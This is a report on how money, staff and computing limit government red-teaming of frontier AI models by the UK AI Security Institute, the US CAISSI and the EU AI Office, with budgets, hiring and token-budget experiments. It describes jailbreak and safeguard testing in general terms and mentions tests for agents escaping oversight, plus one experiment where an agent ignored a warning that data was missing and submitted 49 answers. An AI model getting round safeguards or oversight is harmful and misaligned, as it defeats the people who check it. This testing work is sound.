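# How money, time and staff limit government red-teaming of AI

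## What government red-teaming of AI is and what it requires

In government red-teaming of AI, public bodies attack and probe advanced AI models to find out how the models could fail or help someone do harm. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of it is pre-deployment testing, done before a developer releases a model. Britain set up a body for this work in November 2023, an American counterpart was signing agreements with developers by August 2024, and the European Union's AI Office gained legal powers to test models in August 2026.

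Developers also test their own models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that an outside body can check a developer's claims without a conflict of interest, and that a state body can also draw on secret national security information. According to the paper, tests cannot certify a model as safe because the science is too young and a test gives only a snapshot of what a model can do and where its protections are weak.

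### Red-teaming, capability evaluations and safeguard tests

Strictly speaking, red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. A chemist might spend a day posing to a model as a would-be poisoner, trying a new approach whenever it refuses. The AI Security Institute's experts sometimes follow the known steps of a particular crime and see how much the model helps with each. At other times they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

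A capability evaluation tests the limits of what a model can do. The tester might connect the model to a practice computer network, hide a string of characters (the "flag") on one of the machines, and check whether the model retrieves it. The tester doesn't need to pose as a malicious user. Testers often prefer a version of the model without safeguards, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure.

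A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold up under attack. The tester takes a request that the public version of the model refuses, such as one for help stealing passwords, and rewords it until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. A rewording that works is called a "jailbreak".

A capable model whose safeguards fail is more worrying than a very capable model with strong safeguards or a weak model with none, so a government wants to know about both capabilities and safeguards. In practice, testing one overlaps with testing the other, because an expert playing an adversary learns about both in the same session. The term "government red-teaming" usually covers all of this work.

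### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers give it their models voluntarily. In an answer to Parliament in October 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the arrangement as "voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In August 2026 he told Reuters' Paul Sandle that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough.

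The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and this report uses that abbreviation for all periods. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how an executive order imposing the term changed the vocabulary used at NASA.

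CAISSI's access also depends on companies' consent. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks under voluntary agreements. CAISSI formally reports to the director of NIST, but its officials now also report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

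Since November 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has belonged to a testing taskforce that CAISSI chairs. The NSA's role grew in June 2026, when the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had the agency's director decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to call for early government access. Developers may still decline to give that access.

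Of the bodies covered here, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel a developer to cooperate. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. It may appoint outside experts to do the work and request access to the model, including the source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The office treats them as a fallback, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as its first tool. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests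 on 24 August, seeking information but not access to a model.

Other countries are building testing capacity too. *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (Ayres and Charlton) announced cooperation between the Australian AI Safety Institute and AISI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the members of an international network that is developing shared test methods.

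### Tokens, token budgets and agents

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Processing each token takes computing power, and developers usually charge by the token, so the number of tokens roughly indicates what a test costs to run.

An AI agent is a model working in a loop with software tools. It reads the task, issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating until it finishes or something stops it. The surrounding software, which testers call "scaffolding", supplies the tools, the standing instructions and some help in recovering from errors.

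Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because at each step the model reads the record of everything so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, a run of *n* steps involves reading about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, which is 55,000 for ten steps and roughly 5 million for a hundred. Storing and reusing earlier computation lowers the price, but long tasks still cost much more than short ones.

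For this reason, testers set a token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write in one attempt and therefore how much computing it may use. A model that reaches the cap stops, and testers normally count the attempt as a failure. This result doesn't show whether the model is unable to do the task or needed more tokens.

### A test from start to finish

The fullest description of the procedure here comes from the AI Security Institute, which wrote it before changing its name in February 2025. Details have probably changed since, but the nature of the job determines the order of the work.

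Government red-teaming starts with an agreement between the testers and the developer on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long and under what secrecy. AISI asks for both the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further and talk with the engineers who know it best. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Negotiating these terms takes little money and mainly uses calendar time. If talks run on towards the release date, they shorten the test window, which is the time between a tester getting access to a model and the model's release.

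Next, the testers choose which threats to test for. CAISSI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI's list is longer and has included manipulation of people's beliefs and agents that escape human oversight. To choose well, testers must trace a path from an ability they can measure, such as writing a certain kind of code, to a real-world harm, such as an attack on a power grid. This work mainly requires skilled people, some of whom must be experts in the harm itself. It also often depends on highly sensitive information about who might attempt the harm.

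Building the tasks also takes mainly skilled people. Specialists write the questions and marking schemes, and engineers build practice networks. Where a direct test would be dangerous, experts have to devise a harmless substitute and show that it measures the right thing. Testers also need baselines, which are scores from people or earlier models, to make sense of the results. None of this requires the new model, and AISI tries to finish it beforehand, including a draft of the final report, so that the test window can be spent on testing. This is much easier for a body with permanent staff than for one that assembles a team for each model.

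Once the model arrives, the testers start elicitation, which means finding the tools, instructions and settings that bring out a model's full ability. They rewrite prompts, adjust the settings that make answers more or less varied, improve the scaffolding, look for jailbreaks and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They do this on a separate set of practice tasks, since tuning on the real ones would inflate the score. Skilled people are again the main input, but now they have limited time. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its methods need much more work before it could claim to bring out as much of a model's ability as a well-motivated attacker could.

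The next step is to run the attempts, which mainly takes money for computing. Models behave somewhat differently each time, so a single attempt provides little evidence. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 5 percent, one attempt will miss the ability 95 percent of the time, ten will reveal it about 40 percent of the time, and fifty about 92 percent. Even after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Computing costs rise with the number of attempts, and a hundred tasks with ten attempts each and a budget of a million tokens per attempt could use a billion tokens. Sessions with human experts cannot be scaled up in this way, and AISI usually runs each of its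 expert scenarios only once.

After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, which are full records of what the model read, wrote and did. A score alone can mislead, since an agent may fail because a tool in the practice network was broken, or succeed by a shortcut the designers didn't mean to leave open. Other AI models can do much of the marking, once human experts have checked that the models' marks agree with their own. Skilled people still have to judge why a run went as it did, and long agent runs produce a great deal to read.

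The last step is to report the findings. The developer should get them early enough to repair a weak safeguard before release, and ministers or officials need them in a form they can act on. CAISSI's staff write briefings and memos for the rest of the US government, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, though the Associated Press found that by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research. Reporting mainly takes calendar time, most of it for checking. AISI estimated that a light, automated test takes a few days to run, but one to two weeks in total, including quality checks and reporting.

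Few models need every step in full. AISI planned three levels of testing: a light automated test, a standard one with some manual elicitation and expert probing (one to two weeks), and an elevated one with full expert red-teaming (several weeks). A worrying result at one level triggers the next. This saves a lot of staff time, but if the light test misses a danger that the heavier ones would find, AISI never runs them. AISI called it an open question how often this would happen.

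### Limits on resources and limits on access

Government red-teaming requires access to the AI model and engineers to test it. A tester that lacks either can do little or nothing. More funding helps with a shortage of engineers, but access requires the developer's agreement or a law.

The EU has gone furthest on access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), its source code and the machines that host it. The Commission can set a deadline, require a minimum speed of response, and make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The Commission still needs people to use that access, and Christoph judged in May 2026 that the AI Office was badly short of resources for its mandate. AISI and CAISSI depend on developers'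 consent, and if a developer withdrew it, their staff would have no new models from that developer to test before release.

The time available for testing depends on both access and resources. The developer controls when testers receive the model and when it is released, so a ministry cannot extend the window by spending more. How much testing fits into the window depends on staff, computing and preparation. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar version of each model, which would give it more time without delaying the release, provided that the results also apply to the final version. When testing is said to have been too short, asking whether more money would have solved the problem helps to distinguish a lack of resources from a lack of access.

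### Kinds of evidence

Public records, such as accounts, staff lists and job advertisements, show what resources a testing body has, but not what it would have found with more. Experiments come closer to showing that, because researchers can hold a model fixed, vary the tokens, hours or skill that go into a test, and measure how the result changes, though they use practice tasks rather than real attacks. Published test reports describe the conditions of actual tests, including the days available and sometimes the work left undone, but testers and developers choose what to disclose. Cost estimates for a testing body that does not yet exist are only as accurate as their assumptions about salaries, computing and the number of models.

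Governments have regulated other industries for longer than AI. Case histories from cars, nuclear plants, airports, aircraft and banks can show how governments built or borrowed testing capacity and what went wrong, though each industry differs from AI in ways that may matter. Drug regulation is unusual in having enough similar decisions for statisticians to estimate how extra reviewers and fixed deadlines affected the speed of approval and the safety problems found afterwards.

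## Public records: budgets, headcount and hiring

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States both test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AISI's budget is almost six times as large. In 2026 AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI had about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and less than a third as many staff. Both bodies need the same kinds of specialists as the companies whose models they test.

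### AISI's budget

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, far less than the companies it tests have. In July 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon told the House of Lords that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. That is about 7,600 times the institute's annual funding. Much of the money goes on chips and data centres, so the ratio doesn't compare testing budgets, but it does suggest that the companies could easily outbid the institute for staff.

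AISI's £66 million budget pays for research on making AI safer, advice to policymakers, free testing software and grants to outside researchers, as well as testing. The grants total more than £15 million, which would be nearly a quarter of a single year's budget if AISI paid them all in that year, and a smaller share if it spread them over several years.

Dividing the budget by the number of technical staff gives up to £660,000 per person. That is far above a civil service salary, so much of the money must go on other things, such as grants, computing, and policy and operations staff.

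AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme to build an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second). That figure covers all of this computing, which AISI shares with other researchers. The machines have limited use in testing the most advanced commercial models, because developers usually keep the weights private and run the models on servers they control. They are more useful for testing models whose weights anyone can download, and for AISI's own research.

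AISI's funding is fairly secure for the next few years. It received £240 million in the government's June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last just over three and a half years.

### The October 2026 funding

On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The effect on testing depends partly on how many years the money covers. It would add £60 million a year over two years, nearly doubling the budget, or £30 million a year over four, an increase of about 45 percent. The money is for research and technical standards as well as for testing new systems.

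AISI's share was 29 percent of the £415 million that Healey announced for AI security that day. A centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure will get £70 million, and a programme that uses AI agents for cyber defence will get £60 million. The largest sum, £165 million, is for protection against biological threats. It includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

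OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the lab with resources worth up to £200 million, twice the government's own contribution. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists what each company has promised:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), as well as access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

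None of this is money for red-teaming. The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, and its first task is to use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Keeping it separate also means the companies aren't paying for tests of their own models. Model credits are worth less to a public body than the same amount in cash, since the lab can't use them to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment.

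The lab could even make AISI harder to staff, because the Cabinet Office wants the lab to attract leading technical people from industry and universities, where AISI also recruits. AISI needs some specialists who understand both biology and advanced AI to test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and such specialists are scarce.

### CAISSI's budget

CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. It has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, and is spreading the loan over two years. That gives it about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its present funding unless Congress replaces the money.

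Published comparisons with Britain differ because some include the loan. Transformer's figure, which includes it, gave AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News left it out and reported CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of AISI's. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and a House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the House Appropriations Committee's July ceiling. That would still be only about a quarter of AISI's budget.

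CAISI's budget is only part of what the United States spends on testing AI. The NSA also takes part, and its budget is secret, so outsiders can't add up the American total. CAISI also benefits from British spending, because it has an agreement with Britain's AISI to share research and testing, and AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that evaluators in the United States already use Inspect.

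### How many people do the testing

In its annual report, published in July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) stated that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff. In October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), referred to "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. These figures are too imprecise to show whether the institute grew between July and October.

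Only some of these people attack models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven examples of its research areas, including how well safeguards work, how much models help with cyberattacks, how AI could influence people's views, and how society could become more resilient. If AISI divided 100 people evenly among the seven, each area would have about 14. The real split is probably uneven, but the number working on any one danger is likely much smaller than the total. Some of them will be building tools or studying how to control future systems while others test the latest release.

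Transformer reported only that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. If that comparison uses AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISSI has around 30 people. If it also includes AISI's policy and operations teams, CAISSI could have more. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per person. The difference could pay for a lot of computing and outside research.

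The latest figures for the two bodies are as follows:

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (June 2026) | About $15 million, including $5 million from a loan (2026) |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's staff (July 2026) |
| Recent funding decisions | £240 million (June 2025) and an additional £120 million (October 2026) | $10 million loan, spread over two years |
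| Leadership | Two directors (November 2026) | Acting director (November 2026) |

Headcount is an even poorer guide to how much testing the EU AI Office can do. The office may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it could run a large test with few testers of its own, and the cost would appear in its contracts. It would still need staff who knew enough to choose the experts and check their work.

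### CAISSI's leadership and the White House

CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November CAISSI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

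Over the same period the White House became more involved in running the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This comes from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news site The Information. If CAISSI has about 30 people, the move would take about a tenth of its staff.

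In November, two former government officials revealed that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to ABC News, critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

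CAISI's main difficulty in 2026 was getting anyone to act on its work. It appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted access to them. Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Having more testers would not have given the tests more influence on that decision.

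It has also become harder for outsiders to judge what CAISI does with its money. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for three recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger budget may be part of the reason. But developers choose what these documents include, and CAISI may have reported problems privately, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing.

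### Pay and the competition for specialists

AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it has still recruited top technical people into government. Its leaders' careers support this. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

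These examples show that some senior people will accept lower pay, perhaps because they care about the work or want a say in government policy. They don't show how many others turned the jobs down, or how many would stay if a company made them an offer. A few prominent posts may be easier to fill at lower pay than dozens of engineering jobs with less influence.

Government jobs pay partly in benefits. When DSIT advertised for someone to lead an AISI research team, it offered an employer pension contribution of 28.97 percent of salary and at least 25 days of paid leave. The pension is generous, but it is worth most to people who plan to spend many years in the civil service. It probably does less to attract a young engineer who plans to stay for two years and could otherwise get shares in a fast-growing AI company.

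Politics can further limit whom a government can hire. The people who know most about frontier models tend to have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If a government distrusts one of those companies, as the Trump administration distrusted Anthropic when it removed Burns, it loses some of the best-qualified candidates. Such a removal also discourages others, who may not want to leave a secure job for one that could end within a week.

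### How AISI hires quickly

Britain normally fills civil service jobs through fair and open competition, advertising each post and choosing the best applicant on merit. This protects against favouritism but is slower than AI specialists are used to. People in their field normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

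The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act. It may do so when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and the arrangement developed as follows:

1. DSIT made a business case. It argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the government didn't already have people with the necessary skills.
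2. The Commission tried out "class approvals". Under a class approval, AISI could hire a small number of people for particular types of role without asking for permission each time, as long as it followed agreed conditions.
3. AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. The conditions of the class approvals required interviews of both kinds.
4. AISI reported regularly on how it was using the approvals, and the Commission checked that it was keeping to the conditions.
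5. As the Commission gained confidence in the process, it expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more appointments in this way. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

The second step saves the most time. If the Commission had to consider every candidate separately, each hire would wait for its decision, and a company could make the candidate an offer in the meantime. With a class approval, the Commission examines the type of job and the selection method once, and AISI can then hire as fast as it can interview.

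The interviews and reporting make it harder for managers to hire their friends, but they are a weaker protection than an open advertisement, because qualified people can't apply for a job they never hear of. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director level in the senior civil service) and above. Outsiders can therefore check the most senior appointments, but this rule doesn't require the Commission to list the engineers who do most of the testing.

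### Fixed terms, turnover and vetting

Exceptions give departments access to specialist skills for a fixed period. This suits people who want to work briefly in government before returning to industry or a university, but AISI has to keep replacing them.

If a team of 100 people all had two-year contracts and left when the contracts ended, the team would have to fill 50 posts a year to stay the same size. If each post stayed empty for three months, the team would lose 12.5 person-years of work a year, about an eighth of its capacity. If it could fill each post in a week, it would lose only about one person-year. With four-year contracts, both losses would halve. AISI's real losses depend on how many of its staff have fixed terms, how long the terms are and how many people stay on afterwards.

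Staff departures can slow testing even after the empty posts are filled. The people who built the practice networks and marking schemes are usually the quickest at using them. A replacement, however talented, has to learn how the tools work and which odd results come from faults in the test. If experienced testers leave just before a major release, the institute may get less done with the same headcount. ABC News reported that CAISSI had also lost staff, and its team is so small that each departure could leave a whole subject without an expert.

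Testers hired under an exception still need security clearance if they work with secret intelligence about terrorists or hostile states. Checks take longer when an applicant has lived in several countries, which is a problem for an institute that recruits from around the world. New staff can start on unclassified work, such as improving the testing software, while they wait. This doesn't help much if the institute is short of people who can design tests around secret information.

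### Growing demands on the staff

By July 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since its creation in November 2023. Its duties have grown since then. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, gave AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre the job of working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Narayan announced on the same day that AISI would help to shape international technical standards. The government announced the extra £120 million twelve days later, but hiring and training staff takes time.

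Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want the institute to help build up Britain's private testing industry and do more research on new threats. They advise it against becoming a research funder or leading the introduction of AI into public services. Their advice makes sense if AISI is limited by its number of skilled people, because a specialist who spends a month drafting standards or reviewing grant applications has a month less for testing.

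In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government decided to abolish DSIT and make AISI part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes twelve months and that companies would produce three generations of frontier models in that time, Computer Weekly reported. The move could temporarily disrupt hiring and administration, though it also brings the institute closer to the prime minister.

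On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the risks from advanced AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript. The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, that this appears to be speeding up development, and that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Neither passage mentions money or staff.

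If they are right, AISI will have more models to test each year. Burnham also told the committee that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies. If AISI had to supply those experts, placing three at each of five companies would take 15 of its roughly 100 technical staff.

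## Experiments: how results depend on computing, hours and skill

In 2026 AISI gave models the same tasks with larger and larger token budgets and found that tests with the usual budgets had missed much of what recent models can do, especially in hacking. There is less evidence on how results change with the hours and skill of human testers.

### Raising the token budget

AISI ran its first large experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each organisation gave some of its private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, and Irregular limited each to 1,000 turns (steps in an agent's loop). A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that condenses the earlier parts of an attempt's record.

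Older and newer models both did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Earlier models had tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. AISI's samples were large enough to show this effect, but too small to give precise success rates.

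In July AISI followed up with tests in software, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare as well as hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports some of the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, which was 80 percent in this study. On the hacking tasks, the best models had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

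The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens. A government that tested every model at the lower budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and their rate of progress. *CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model built for cybersecurity, similarly argues that a hacking score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

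### Why long tasks need so many tokens

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and compared the time each would take a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *k* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *k* is 0.7. The Last Ones, an AISI practice network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

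AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula allows. Under the formula, going from one hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by at most 40, which turns 3 million into 120 million. AISI released both sets of figures before the full analysis, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so estimates of the cost of testing week-long tasks could be off by a factor of ten.

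A similar pattern appears in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with the fastest human solvers on a well-known puzzle collection, and most of its exponents are below 1. The models' main weakness was reliability, since their chance of success fell sharply on problems that took people longer. For tasks like these, a tester may learn more from making more attempts than from making longer ones.

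### Where extra computing did not help

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the detailed results behind much of AISI's July summary in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using the same scaffolding. Each model tried every task ten times and could submit several answers per attempt. Models were told whether each answer was right in half of the attempts and got no feedback in the other half. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded the level normally used in published tests.

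| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
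| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because testers already run them with large token budgets. AISI found that raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on them by about 25 percent. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems.

On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly changed when the computing budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI says this is because extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model answering a patient's question cannot check its answer this way. On AISI's hacking tasks, where a model can check its work, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

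Testers can also use extra computing to start again from scratch. When McFadyen and colleagues split one large computing budget among ten attempts and counted the best, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50 to 78 percent. The higher figure measures what someone could get from the model if they could recognise the best of ten answers, so a criminal who can't tell good advice from bad would gain less.

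Some failures are unrelated to the budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn their own abilities into reusable tools that need little computing power. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent chose to stop. One agent read the beginning of a file, ignored a warning that the rest was missing, and concluded that it had 49 items to process when there were millions. It submitted 49 answers and left nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

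Extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher spending raised success on a set of hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on a set of defensive ones. If that holds more widely, a test with a small budget would understate attackers' abilities more than defenders'.

### What each further gain costs

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model's success rate is *S*₀ at a budget of *B*₀, its rate at a larger budget *B* is roughly

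*S*(*B*) = *S*₀ + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

where *g* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds roughly 5.4 points. The first doubling, from 2 to 4 million, costs an extra 2 million tokens per attempt. Going from 50 to 100 million costs an extra 50 million for the same gain, and the doubling after that costs 100 million. The rule must fail eventually, since no model can succeed more than 100 percent of the time.

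To decide where to stop, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a task under three different caps:

- At $1 per attempt, one attempt succeeds, so the cost per success is $100.
- At $4 per attempt, 20 succeed, and the cost per success falls to $20.
- At $10 per attempt, 25 succeed, and it rises to $40, because much of the extra money goes on attempts that were already hopeless.

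AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their own data. A tester can use the cheapest point, $4 in the example, to see what an attack would cost someone who wanted many successes at the lowest price. But a hostile state might need only one success and not care about the price, so a government should sometimes test well past that point. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve new tasks.

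Testers can also save money without lowering the cap. One long run shows what would have happened at every smaller budget, if the tester records when the model succeeded. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says stops testing where the estimate is already precise and continues where it isn't. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) borrows a method from school examinations, in which examiners estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty separately. The method used a model's ability on easier questions to predict, fairly well, how much repeated attempts would help on harder ones. The paper studied many short attempts, so testers would still need some expensive runs to find out whether the method works for long agent tasks.

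### The cost of a test run

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run in the March study and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular paid under $1 for its easier tasks, up to $20 for most of the others and nearly $100 for a few.

As an illustration, 100 tasks with 10 attempts at each would require 1,000 runs. These would cost $10,000 at $10 per run, or $60,000 if every run cost the $60 maximum, which even a small testing body could pay.

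If each of the 100 tasks would take a person a week, and a model needs a billion tokens per attempt, each run would use 20 times the March limit. Scaling up the March costs gives $200 to $1,200 per run, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for the set's 1,000 runs. At about $2.30 per million tokens, roughly what AISI paid in a more recent hacking test, the set would cost $2.3 million. That is about 15 percent of CAISSI's yearly funding, for testing one model on one subject. Testing a model every month would cost about $28 million a year, nearly twice CAISSI's funding. If the power law is more accurate than AISI's round numbers, a week-long task needs closer to 100 million tokens, and the cost would fall by about 90 percent.

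The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, the $2.3 million set would cost less than $180,000 a year later.

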